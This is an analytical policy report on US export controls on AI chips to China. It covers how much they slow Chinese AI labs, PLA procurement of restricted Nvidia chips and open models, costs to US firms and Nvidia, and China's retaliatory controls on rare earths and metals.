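McGuire made the boldest forecast, in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. If the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce on its own until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That could let it build some of the world's largest AI data centers and help its labs close the gap. The forecast assumes that Beijing would let the chips in and Chinese production would grow slowly. Huawei's output now looks higher than McGuire assumed, but three million H200s would still be more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

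The table uses the lag formula to give a rough estimate of how many months such sales could take off the lag if the extra H200s raised every Chinese lab's computing power in proportion. At the end of 2025, China had chips equal to about 1.86 million H100s, including smuggled ones.

| Extra H200s | Increase in China's compute | Reduction if effective compute grows 12-fold a year | Reduction if it grows 4-fold |
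|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (estimated deliveries to early November 2026) | 2% | 3 days | 6 days |
| 900,000 (approximate limit under the January rule) | 48% | 2 months | 3 months |
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario) | 161% | 5 months | 8 months |

These figures are probably too high for most labs because they leave out rented chips and the chips China has added in 2026. Including those would make any extra supply a smaller share of the total. The figures could be too low for a single company that received most of the shipment. They also exclude any change in US labs' chip supply. If sales to China used up factory capacity that US customers needed, the gap would shrink further because US labs would get fewer chips while Chinese labs got more.

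In the longer term, the effect of the controls also depends on whether selling American chips to China would hold back Huawei (see the previous section). The Institute for Progress doubts that it would, and concludes that withholding powerful chips such as the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip proposed for China, does most to preserve the US advantage in the short term.

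## Have the controls kept AI from China's military?

The controls have not kept AI from China's military. Organizations tied to the military have kept ordering restricted Nvidia chips since 2022, and procurement records show that some have bought them. The controls have made the chips scarcer and more expensive, but running an AI model for military use takes so few chips that smugglers can easily supply them. The controls are more likely to hold back the military indirectly, by slowing the Chinese companies whose models it uses.

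### What the purchasing records show

Most of the public evidence comes from tenders and contract notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, posts online. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was studying these before the 2022 controls. For its paper *Silicon Twist*, CSET searched 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed. The seven suppliers were Chinese intermediaries, and none was on a US list of restricted buyers. Probably none of the 97 chips needed an export license from any government.

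*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covered 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. It counted 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Of these, 243 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, but the state-owned companies won more money ($243 million against $101 million). Most of the 243 companies were not under US sanctions.

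The contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that listed a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is less than the price of one server with eight good Nvidia chips. Many of the contracts were for software, drones or research and included no such chips.

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a report from the business-data company WireScreen, draws on more than 3,800 military and government records and traces a network of 374 companies. PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. The count includes years when Chinese dealers could buy the A100 freely, so it does not measure evasion. Costello concludes that the controls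 caused "friction and shortages" but did not cut off access.

Public tenders leave out classified purchases, and the PLA awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020 alone, according to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*. A tender shows what a unit wanted and a contract notice shows who won, but neither proves that the goods were delivered or used. The records probably also exaggerate the role of civilian companies, since the PLA publishes tenders partly to reach new suppliers. Outsiders also cannot easily check the findings. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviewed more than 9,000 requests but did not cite individual documents, which are no longer online.

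### Restricted chips at military-linked institutions

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 its management school bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), roughly twice the usual price, as Baptista (2026) reported in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to requests for comment.

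In January the university's cybersecurity school rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months, to adapt and train AI models. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly what the management school paid for a single chip. No licensed H200s had reached China at that time, so the rented chips either had entered China in breach of US rules or were in another country.

Military-linked universities may buy chips for ordinary research. This may be true of the two chips at the management school and many of the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in university records. But C4ADS also reports that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. According to its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), they used their academic status to justify imports, and the chips were often hidden in large orders for many products.

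Chinese buyers can get some useful hardware without smuggling. In June 2026 the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which the United States had put on the Entity List in 2021, awarded a contract worth about $22,000 for RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) notes that the DGX Spark is sold openly in China. Selling one to the Jinan center breaks US rules, but a local dealer with a few in stock has little reason to fear enforcement by BIS.

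Nvidia says export controls have effectively shut it out of China's market for AI data centers. But a Reuters review found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that used its restricted chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Both can be true, because resellers and smugglers can supply the chips even if Nvidia sells none there itself.

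### DeepSeek and Qwen in uniform

The PLA also gets AI from Chinese companies that publish their models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models over six months in 2025.

McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes several requests. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and had functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

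These requests do not show that DeepSeek works with the PLA. Anyone can download DeepSeek's published weights, so a military contractor can build on them without the company's help or knowledge. A White House memo, reported in November 2025, claimed that Alibaba, which makes Qwen, helps the Chinese military against American targets. Alibaba has denied this.

American companies have the same problem. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with PLA ties had built a military chatbot on Meta's open model Llama, although its terms forbid military use. The "DeepSeek-70B" in one PLA request is probably a version that DeepSeek built on Llama. Chip controls cannot prevent this, because the models are already trained and their weights are public.

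### How much computing military AI needs

| Military use | Where it runs | Rough need |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing targets from a drone or missile | A small chip on the weapon | About 1 trillion operations per second |
| Intelligence analysis and planning with a language model | Servers | A few chips for one unit, hundreds for a large force |
| Simulating aircraft, radar or nuclear weapons | Supercomputers | Dozens of chips to a whole supercomputer |
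| Hacking with AI agents | Data centers | Grows with the number of agents |
| Training a leading model | The largest data centers | Tens of thousands of chips for months |

**Weapons** need the least computing power. A small image-recognition model takes about 30 billion operations per picture, so processing 30 pictures a second takes 0.9 trillion operations per second. With 8-bit numbers, that is a TPP of about 7, while the US limit for chips not meant for data centers is 4,800. Restricted chips would also suit a small drone poorly, since an H100 can draw 700 watts. CSET suggested in an earlier study that the PLA may favor AI built into the weapon or placed close to it, partly because the PLA's networks are vulnerable (CSET, 2021).

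Planning and intelligence systems have to combine reports, images and sensor data, often for many users. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to predict political unrest, choose targets and detect American ships and submarines. Most requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments rather than finished systems.

**Simulation** depends less on AI chips than the other data-center uses do, because much of it needs 64-bit arithmetic and can run on ordinary processors. Some buyers still want Nvidia hardware. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. That is a modest amount of computing, which 18 processors with 64 cores each would deliver in a year. *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026) lists nuclear simulation among the purposes of PLA-linked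 chip requests. But China can use its own processors for simulation. In 2015 the United States blocked sales of Intel processors to several Chinese supercomputing centers, and a year later China had the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese-designed processors.

A chip shortage could hurt the PLA most in **cyber operations**. An attacker with more chips can run more agents against more targets, and a better model finds flaws that a weaker one misses. Kimi K3 does poorly at hacking compared with the newest US models, which suggests that the PLA cannot yet get the best hacking tools from Chinese companies.

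### How many chips would a military user need?

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to use DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B in modeling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, according to McFaul and Bresnick. At 16 bits per weight, the two models take up 140 and 64 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three would barely hold both. Retraining every weight with a standard method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for the larger model, which is within the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s provide. The laboratory may therefore have wanted to adapt the larger model to its own data as well as run it.

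A bigger model does not change the picture much. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and fills about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. One server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, so it can run the full model. Suppose such a server produces 2,000 tokens a second, a cautious figure, and each user needs 20. It can then serve 100 people at once:

chips needed = 8 × simultaneous users ÷ 100

A headquarters with 1,000 people using the model at once would need 80 chips, and a force with 10,000 simultaneous users would need 800. Agents that work around the clock would raise these numbers, and smaller models would lower them.

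Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Eight hundred H200s have about 0.1% of that power, an amount smugglers brought in every 15 hours at the estimated rate for 2025. If governments had stopped 99% of that year's smuggling, the remaining 1% could still have equipped the larger force six times over.

The new limits on renting might not stop such a user either. Eighty H200s are about a tenth of what a foreign data center can devote to Chinese customers before the November 2026 rule requires a license, although other US rules on military users may apply. But the PLA has reason to avoid foreign data centers because it would have to send them secret data.

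### Restricting named buyers or a whole country

The United States has long tried to target military buyers. Silverado, a Washington think tank, names three main lists aimed at companies that help modernize China's military: BIS's Military End-User List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and a similar Treasury Department list. The Entity List has broader purposes but also covers military-linked buyers such as Northwestern Polytechnical University. The first Trump administration's chip controls mostly targeted specific companies such as Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

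Naming buyers leaves civilian trade alone, is easier to defend to allies, and can hurt a large company that has contracts and a reputation to lose. But a small dealer can close and reopen under another name. Of the 1,560 winners in the CSET data, 1,222 won only one contract in two years, so a list of last year's suppliers would miss many of next year's. CSET compared going after these intermediaries to "whack-a-mole". And a civilian university or software company that sells to the PLA may have bought its chips for ordinary reasons.

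A countrywide control avoids the need to tell these buyers apart, because customs officers and exporters need to know only what the chip is and where it is going. In 2022, CSET recommended that the United States and its allies base controls on the technical features of chips, but it opposed a full embargo, which it thought would alienate partners and endanger the American chip industry (CSET). The rule BIS issued that October used technical limits but applied them to every buyer in China.

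Nearly all of the burden of the controls falls on civilians. The PLA contracts with known prices come to about $270 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of the $50 billion that Jensen Huang says the Chinese market is worth to Nvidia. That total leaves out secret purchases but includes many things besides chips. Even if the true figure were ten times as high and all of it went to chips, it would be about 5% of that market.

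Such a broad control is hard to justify as a way to keep chips from the PLA, because the example above shows that it would have to stop almost every chip. McFaul and Bresnick make a better case for it. They argue that the PLA uses China's best models, which come from commercial laboratories that need huge numbers of chips to train them, so limiting the whole country's computing power also limits the quality of military AI. The control can serve this purpose even if there is a lot of smuggling, since 800 smuggled chips are too few to train a leading model.

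It is uncertain how much this slows the PLA. The gap between public Chinese and American models is only months, and an army can easily spend longer than that testing software and training people to use it. Last year's model may be good enough for translating documents or sorting images. A few months could matter more in hacking, where a new model can find flaws before defenders fix them. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents do not show how much AI the PLA has adopted.

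In January 2026, BIS decided to consider H200 sales to China, relying on exporters' promises to keep military buyers out. This made it more important to identify those buyers. That same month, Northwestern Polytechnical University had no trouble finding Chinese suppliers of H200s, which casts doubt on those promises.

### Would China's military depend on American chips?

Huang has argued that selling to China carries little military risk because the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and China does not need them to build its military. The PLA's security concern is plausible, since foreign hardware could have hidden flaws and a war could cut off the supply. Many of the PLA tenders that CSET studied require domestic technology.

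The arithmetic also supports Huang's claim that China's military doesn't need Nvidia's chips. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the Chinese government could reserve a few thousand for the armed forces with little effect on other users. Even if each Huawei chip did only half the work of an H200, 1,600 Huawei chips would serve the 10,000 users in the example.

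But the PLA has kept asking for Nvidia chips. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November 2026 that China was trying to evade the controls to get advanced chips for its military AI. It said that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trailed American ones and called the resulting gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (Stan 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). Developers may also prefer Nvidia for its software, which matters to a unit with a three-month deadline. Requiring domestic technology does not always ensure its use either, as Costello found that procurement records frequently disguised American chips inside "domestic" servers.

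Huang's argument is about the chips the military uses, so it does not address the military's use of models trained on Nvidia chips. A PLA unit that runs DeepSeek's R1 on Huawei hardware still benefits from the Nvidia chips used to train the model.

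## What do the controls cost, and how has China answered?

Some American suppliers have lost customers and sales and cut jobs because of the controls. But Nvidia's sales elsewhere have grown by far more than it lost in China, and its research spending has kept rising. China has answered with export controls of its own, mainly on metals and rare earths that few other countries refine. As of December 9, 2026, it has suspended the harshest of them until January 2027.

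### What US suppliers lost

The most careful cost study is a New York Fed paper on US companies whose Chinese customers BIS put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, matched these lists with a database of suppliers and customers. They then measured how the US suppliers' share prices reacted to each listing:

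abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market and similar factors

They studied 156 suppliers and 250 such events from 2010 to 2022. In the 20 days after a listing, the supplier's shares fell 2.5% more than predicted. That is a loss of $857 million for the average supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156. The total is uncertain. For a shorter period, ending two days after the listing, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.5% to 3.8%, which would put the total between about $80 billion and $200 billion.

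Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the study also used company accounts. It compared the suppliers with similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. The suppliers' revenue fell 8.6% and their jobs 6.6% relative to the comparison group, while their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

Suppliers also gave up more Chinese business than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed at least 60% fewer new ones, probably because they feared that goods would be resold or that more listings would follow. They did not replace their lost Chinese customers within three years, either at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies, however, replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, and the foreign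 companies that already supplied them sold more.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites the $130 billion as the cost of "the new controls", but the study measured the effect of listing individual companies in many industries, not the effect of the countrywide chip rules. Most of its data also predate the AI boom. Before the boom, a chipmaker that lost a Chinese buyer could not count on having other buyers waiting.

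### What Nvidia lost

Nvidia's losses on the H20 are easier to trace to one decision. After BIS imposed a license requirement on April 9, 2025, Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for parts it had agreed to buy. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales the next quarter, or roughly 15% of what it would otherwise have sold. The charge is a cost and the other two figures are revenue, so adding them would overstate the loss. The charge was so large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it.

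Nvidia still received $19.7 billion, about 9% of its revenue, from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong in the year to January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The figure includes products other than AI chips, and Chinese server makers may sell their machines abroad, so it does not show how many AI chips are in China.

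Nvidia has since grown without this market. In the quarter to April 2026, it shipped no H20s or similar chips to China, but its revenue still rose by 85% from a year earlier. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, with about 2% coming from the licensed H200 sales described earlier. Its forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter includes no sales of data center processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

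### Did lost sales cut research?

Chipmakers have long warned that losing sales to China would leave them less money for research. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group estimated that a complete break with China would cost US chip companies 37% of their revenue and force deep cuts in research. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, commissioned that study. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which gets part of its funding from technology companies, makes a similar argument with an economic model in *Decoupling Risks* (2025).

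Both studies model full decoupling, which has not happened. American toolmakers, for example, sold more to China after 2022 than before. The studies also assume that a company's research budget follows its revenue. Nvidia's accounts, collected in *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* and in a later report from Nvidia (2026), do not fit that assumption well:

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Research and development ($ billion) | Research as share of revenue |
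|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 14.2% |
| Year to January 2025 | 130.5 | 12.9 | 9.9% |
| Year to January 2026 | 215.9 | 18.5 | 8.6% |
| Six months to July 2026 | 177.8 | 13.4 | 7.5% |

Nvidia's research spending more than doubled in two years, although its revenue grew much faster. The controls may still have held research spending down, because Nvidia might have spent more if it had sold more. If it had sold another $50 billion a year to China, Huang's figure for that market, and spent 8.6% of that on research, its research budget would have been $4.3 billion a year higher. But Nvidia paid its shareholders about six times that amount in the quarter to July 2026 alone, so a lack of money was not holding its research back.

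The supply shortage also makes lost sales a poor measure of cost. When factories cannot make enough chips, a chip that is not sold to China usually goes to another buyer. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, which suggests that it was worried about getting enough parts rather than finding customers. The argument that lost sales reduce research spending would be stronger in a slump, when a Chinese order could keep a production line busy. It is also stronger for companies that have missed the boom. Intel cut its research budget in 2025, but its main problems were lost market share and expensive factories.

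### China's own export controls

China has often responded within days of a new Western measure:

| Western measure | China's response | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch licensing of lithography machines, June 30, 2023 | Licenses for gallium and germanium, July 3 | In force |
| US chip rule, October 17, 2023 | Stricter licensing of graphite, October 20 | In force, but extra checks on US buyers suspended |
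| US rule on memory and tools, December 2, 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, December 3 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| US tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths, April 4 | In force |
| US Affiliates Rule, September 29, 2025 | Much broader rare earth controls, October 9 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

The timing suggests that China was retaliating, though its officials must have prepared the rules in advance. China imposed the rare earth license requirements of April 2025 in response to tariffs, so it would be wrong to attribute their whole cost to the chip controls. China had cut off rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, long before the United States restricted AI chips.

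Gallium is used in radar and power chips, germanium in fiber optics and night-vision lenses, and rare earth magnets in motors. China makes about 98% of the world's raw gallium and refines around 90% of its rare earths. The markets for these materials are small, but a factory may be unable to run without them. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce US output by $3.4 billion. The rare earth licenses did more visible damage, as in May 2025, when a shortage of magnets stopped production at a Ford plant in Chicago for a week.

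China drew heavily on US law for its broader controls of October 2025. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese license to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. The comparable US threshold, called the de minimis limit, is 25% for most destinations. Beijing also planned case-by-case review of rare earth exports for making advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. The rules that applied outside China were due to start on December 1, 2025, but China suspended them after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported on November 9 that Beijing had extended the pause by two months.

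China made a separate announcement about the metals on November 24. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives January 27 as the new end date. The suspension does not help the Pentagon's suppliers, because China still bans exports of dual-use items to US military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

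China's controls are also evaded. Between December 2024 and April 2025, while the ban was in force, the United States imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, almost as much as in the previous three years together. Much of it was probably Chinese. China's controls have also pushed the United States to build its own supply, much as American controls pushed China to do. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main US rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so the threat of Chinese controls is still effective.

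### Actions against US companies

Beijing has also pressured individual companies. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, which warned that it could lose more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue. In December 2024, a week after a new round of US chip controls, Chinese regulators opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia over its 2020 purchase of the network company Mellanox. They announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, during trade talks. After the summit that October, the White House said China would end its investigations of US chip companies.

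In April 2025 China banned exports of dual-use items to 16 American organizations. That ban is also suspended until January, but sellers still need a license to supply these organizations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule, which preceded the October 2025 escalation, extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations (see the first section). Listed owners' stakes were added together, so the rule covered a company if one listed owner held 30% and another held 25%. A company with a single listed owner holding 40% was not covered, but its suppliers had to treat the stake as a warning sign. WireScreen, a business-data company, estimated that the rule would raise the number of restricted Chinese companies from about 1,300 to about 20,000.

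Supporters of the rule argue that without it, a listed company can escape the restrictions by setting up new subsidiaries faster than BIS can list them. Critics object that exporters have to trace the owners of every customer, often through incomplete Chinese records, and that the rule restricts many companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of the truce with China. It will return after January 10, 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again. BIS has not yet considered the public comments it received but says it will do so in future rulemaking, so the final version may differ.

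### Nexperia, caught between the two

Nexperia, a Dutch company with headquarters in Nijmegen and factories in Germany and Britain, makes simple chips for cars and appliances. Many of these chips cost only a few cents. The company has nothing to do with advanced AI, but it came under the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 because BIS had put its owner, the Chinese electronics company Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024.

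The day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on essential goods to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions. Karremans said he acted because of bad management and the risk that technology would leave Europe, not because of American pressure. But court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to be exempted from the list. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang in early October.

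On October 4 China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70% of the company's chips. Within weeks Honda halted a plant in Mexico, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop work. China began to grant exemptions after the Trump-Xi meeting, and Karremans suspended the Dutch order on November 19. But the company remained split. Its European managers had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, which looked for Chinese suppliers instead. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

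Dutch ministers made their own choice, so the US Affiliates Rule only partly explains the crisis. But the Netherlands had not adopted that rule, and Europe was not at the meeting that eased the crisis. China's rare earth controls of 2025 followed a similar pattern. Reiners writes that Beijing made sure they also hit European companies, although it was responding to US trade actions.

If Nexperia had packaged more of its chips in Europe or Malaysia, Beijing could not have stopped carmakers in a few weeks. Defenders of the controls can therefore blame Europe's weakness on its dependence on China rather than on US policy. But new plants would have taken years to build, and the US rule gave companies no warning.

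### Security rules as bargaining chips

A government that trades away a security control for magnets weakens its claim that the control was necessary. The Trump administration has done this several times. In July 2025 it dropped its license requirement for chip-design software as part of a truce, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that renewed H20 sales were part of the deal on rare earth magnets. The administration then suspended the Affiliates Rule, and that suspension now ends on the same day as China's suspension of its broader rare earth controls. Digitimes' *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the suspension's extension to the trade truce, and Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reported that both governments had formalized the truce's extension before another expected Trump-Xi meeting.

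Defenders of the pause usually argue that it gives the United States time to find other sources of rare earths, and that Washington has not traded away the controls that matter most. The evidence partly supports this. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to license applications for Blackwell chips, and the United States has kept its main limits on tools and memory. But the H200 was also off limits until December 2025. Allies may find it hard to accept costly restrictions on their own companies if they suspect that Washington will later give up its own restrictions for a better trade deal.

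### Will other countries buy elsewhere?

Countries that face US license requirements, as Malaysia and Brazil have since November 2026, have a reason to look for other suppliers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, and withdrew the statement a day later.

Defenders reply that buyers have few alternatives to American chips. Huawei cannot make enough chips for its Chinese customers, let alone for Southeast Asia. Gulf states have also accepted strict conditions to get American hardware. In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, provided the companies met security and reporting requirements. For now the defenders have the better case on AI chips. It will weaken if Chinese production catches up, and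 it is already weaker for goods that several countries make. Crosignani and colleagues found that foreign suppliers of listed Chinese companies gained revenue, especially suppliers in countries allied with the United States.

### Safety talks with China

Critics also argue that the controls make it harder for the US and China to cooperate on AI safety. Beijing may see any proposal to limit dangerous AI as another attempt to hold China back. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side protested against US restrictions.

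The controls have not made agreement between China and the United States impossible. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, two weeks after BIS had tightened its chip rules. A year later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow signed arms control treaties while CoCom's embargo was in force. These examples show that rivals can reach agreements despite export controls, but they don't show how much more the two sides might have agreed without the controls. The declaration and the nuclear statement were also easy to sign, because neither required anyone to stop training a model. An agreement to limit training would be harder to reach, since China would have to accept limits while it was behind.

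### What Taiwan's factories are worth to Beijing

Another objection is that the controls give China less reason to avoid a war over Taiwan. China has long depended on chips from Taiwan, and an invasion would probably stop production there. If US rules already deny China the best of those chips, it has less to lose from invading. It might even gain, because the United States and its allies would lose their main source of advanced processors.

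TSMC's accounts give this argument some support. Chinese customers provided about 20% of its revenue in 2019 and 10% in 2021. Most of that fall came after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, two years before the countrywide chip controls. The share was still about 11% in 2024, so the 2022 rules did not end the trade. China also buys many ordinary Taiwanese chips that the controls do not cover.

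Defenders add that Beijing's decision on Taiwan will depend far more on politics and the chance of military success than on chip supplies, and that the controls reduce that chance if they hold back the Chinese military. The first claim is plausible, but no public evidence shows how Chinese leaders weigh these factors. The second depends on the controls slowing military AI, and there is little evidence that they do. The risk to Taiwan is therefore a real drawback to consider, but nobody can quantify it as the New York Fed economists did the effect on share prices.
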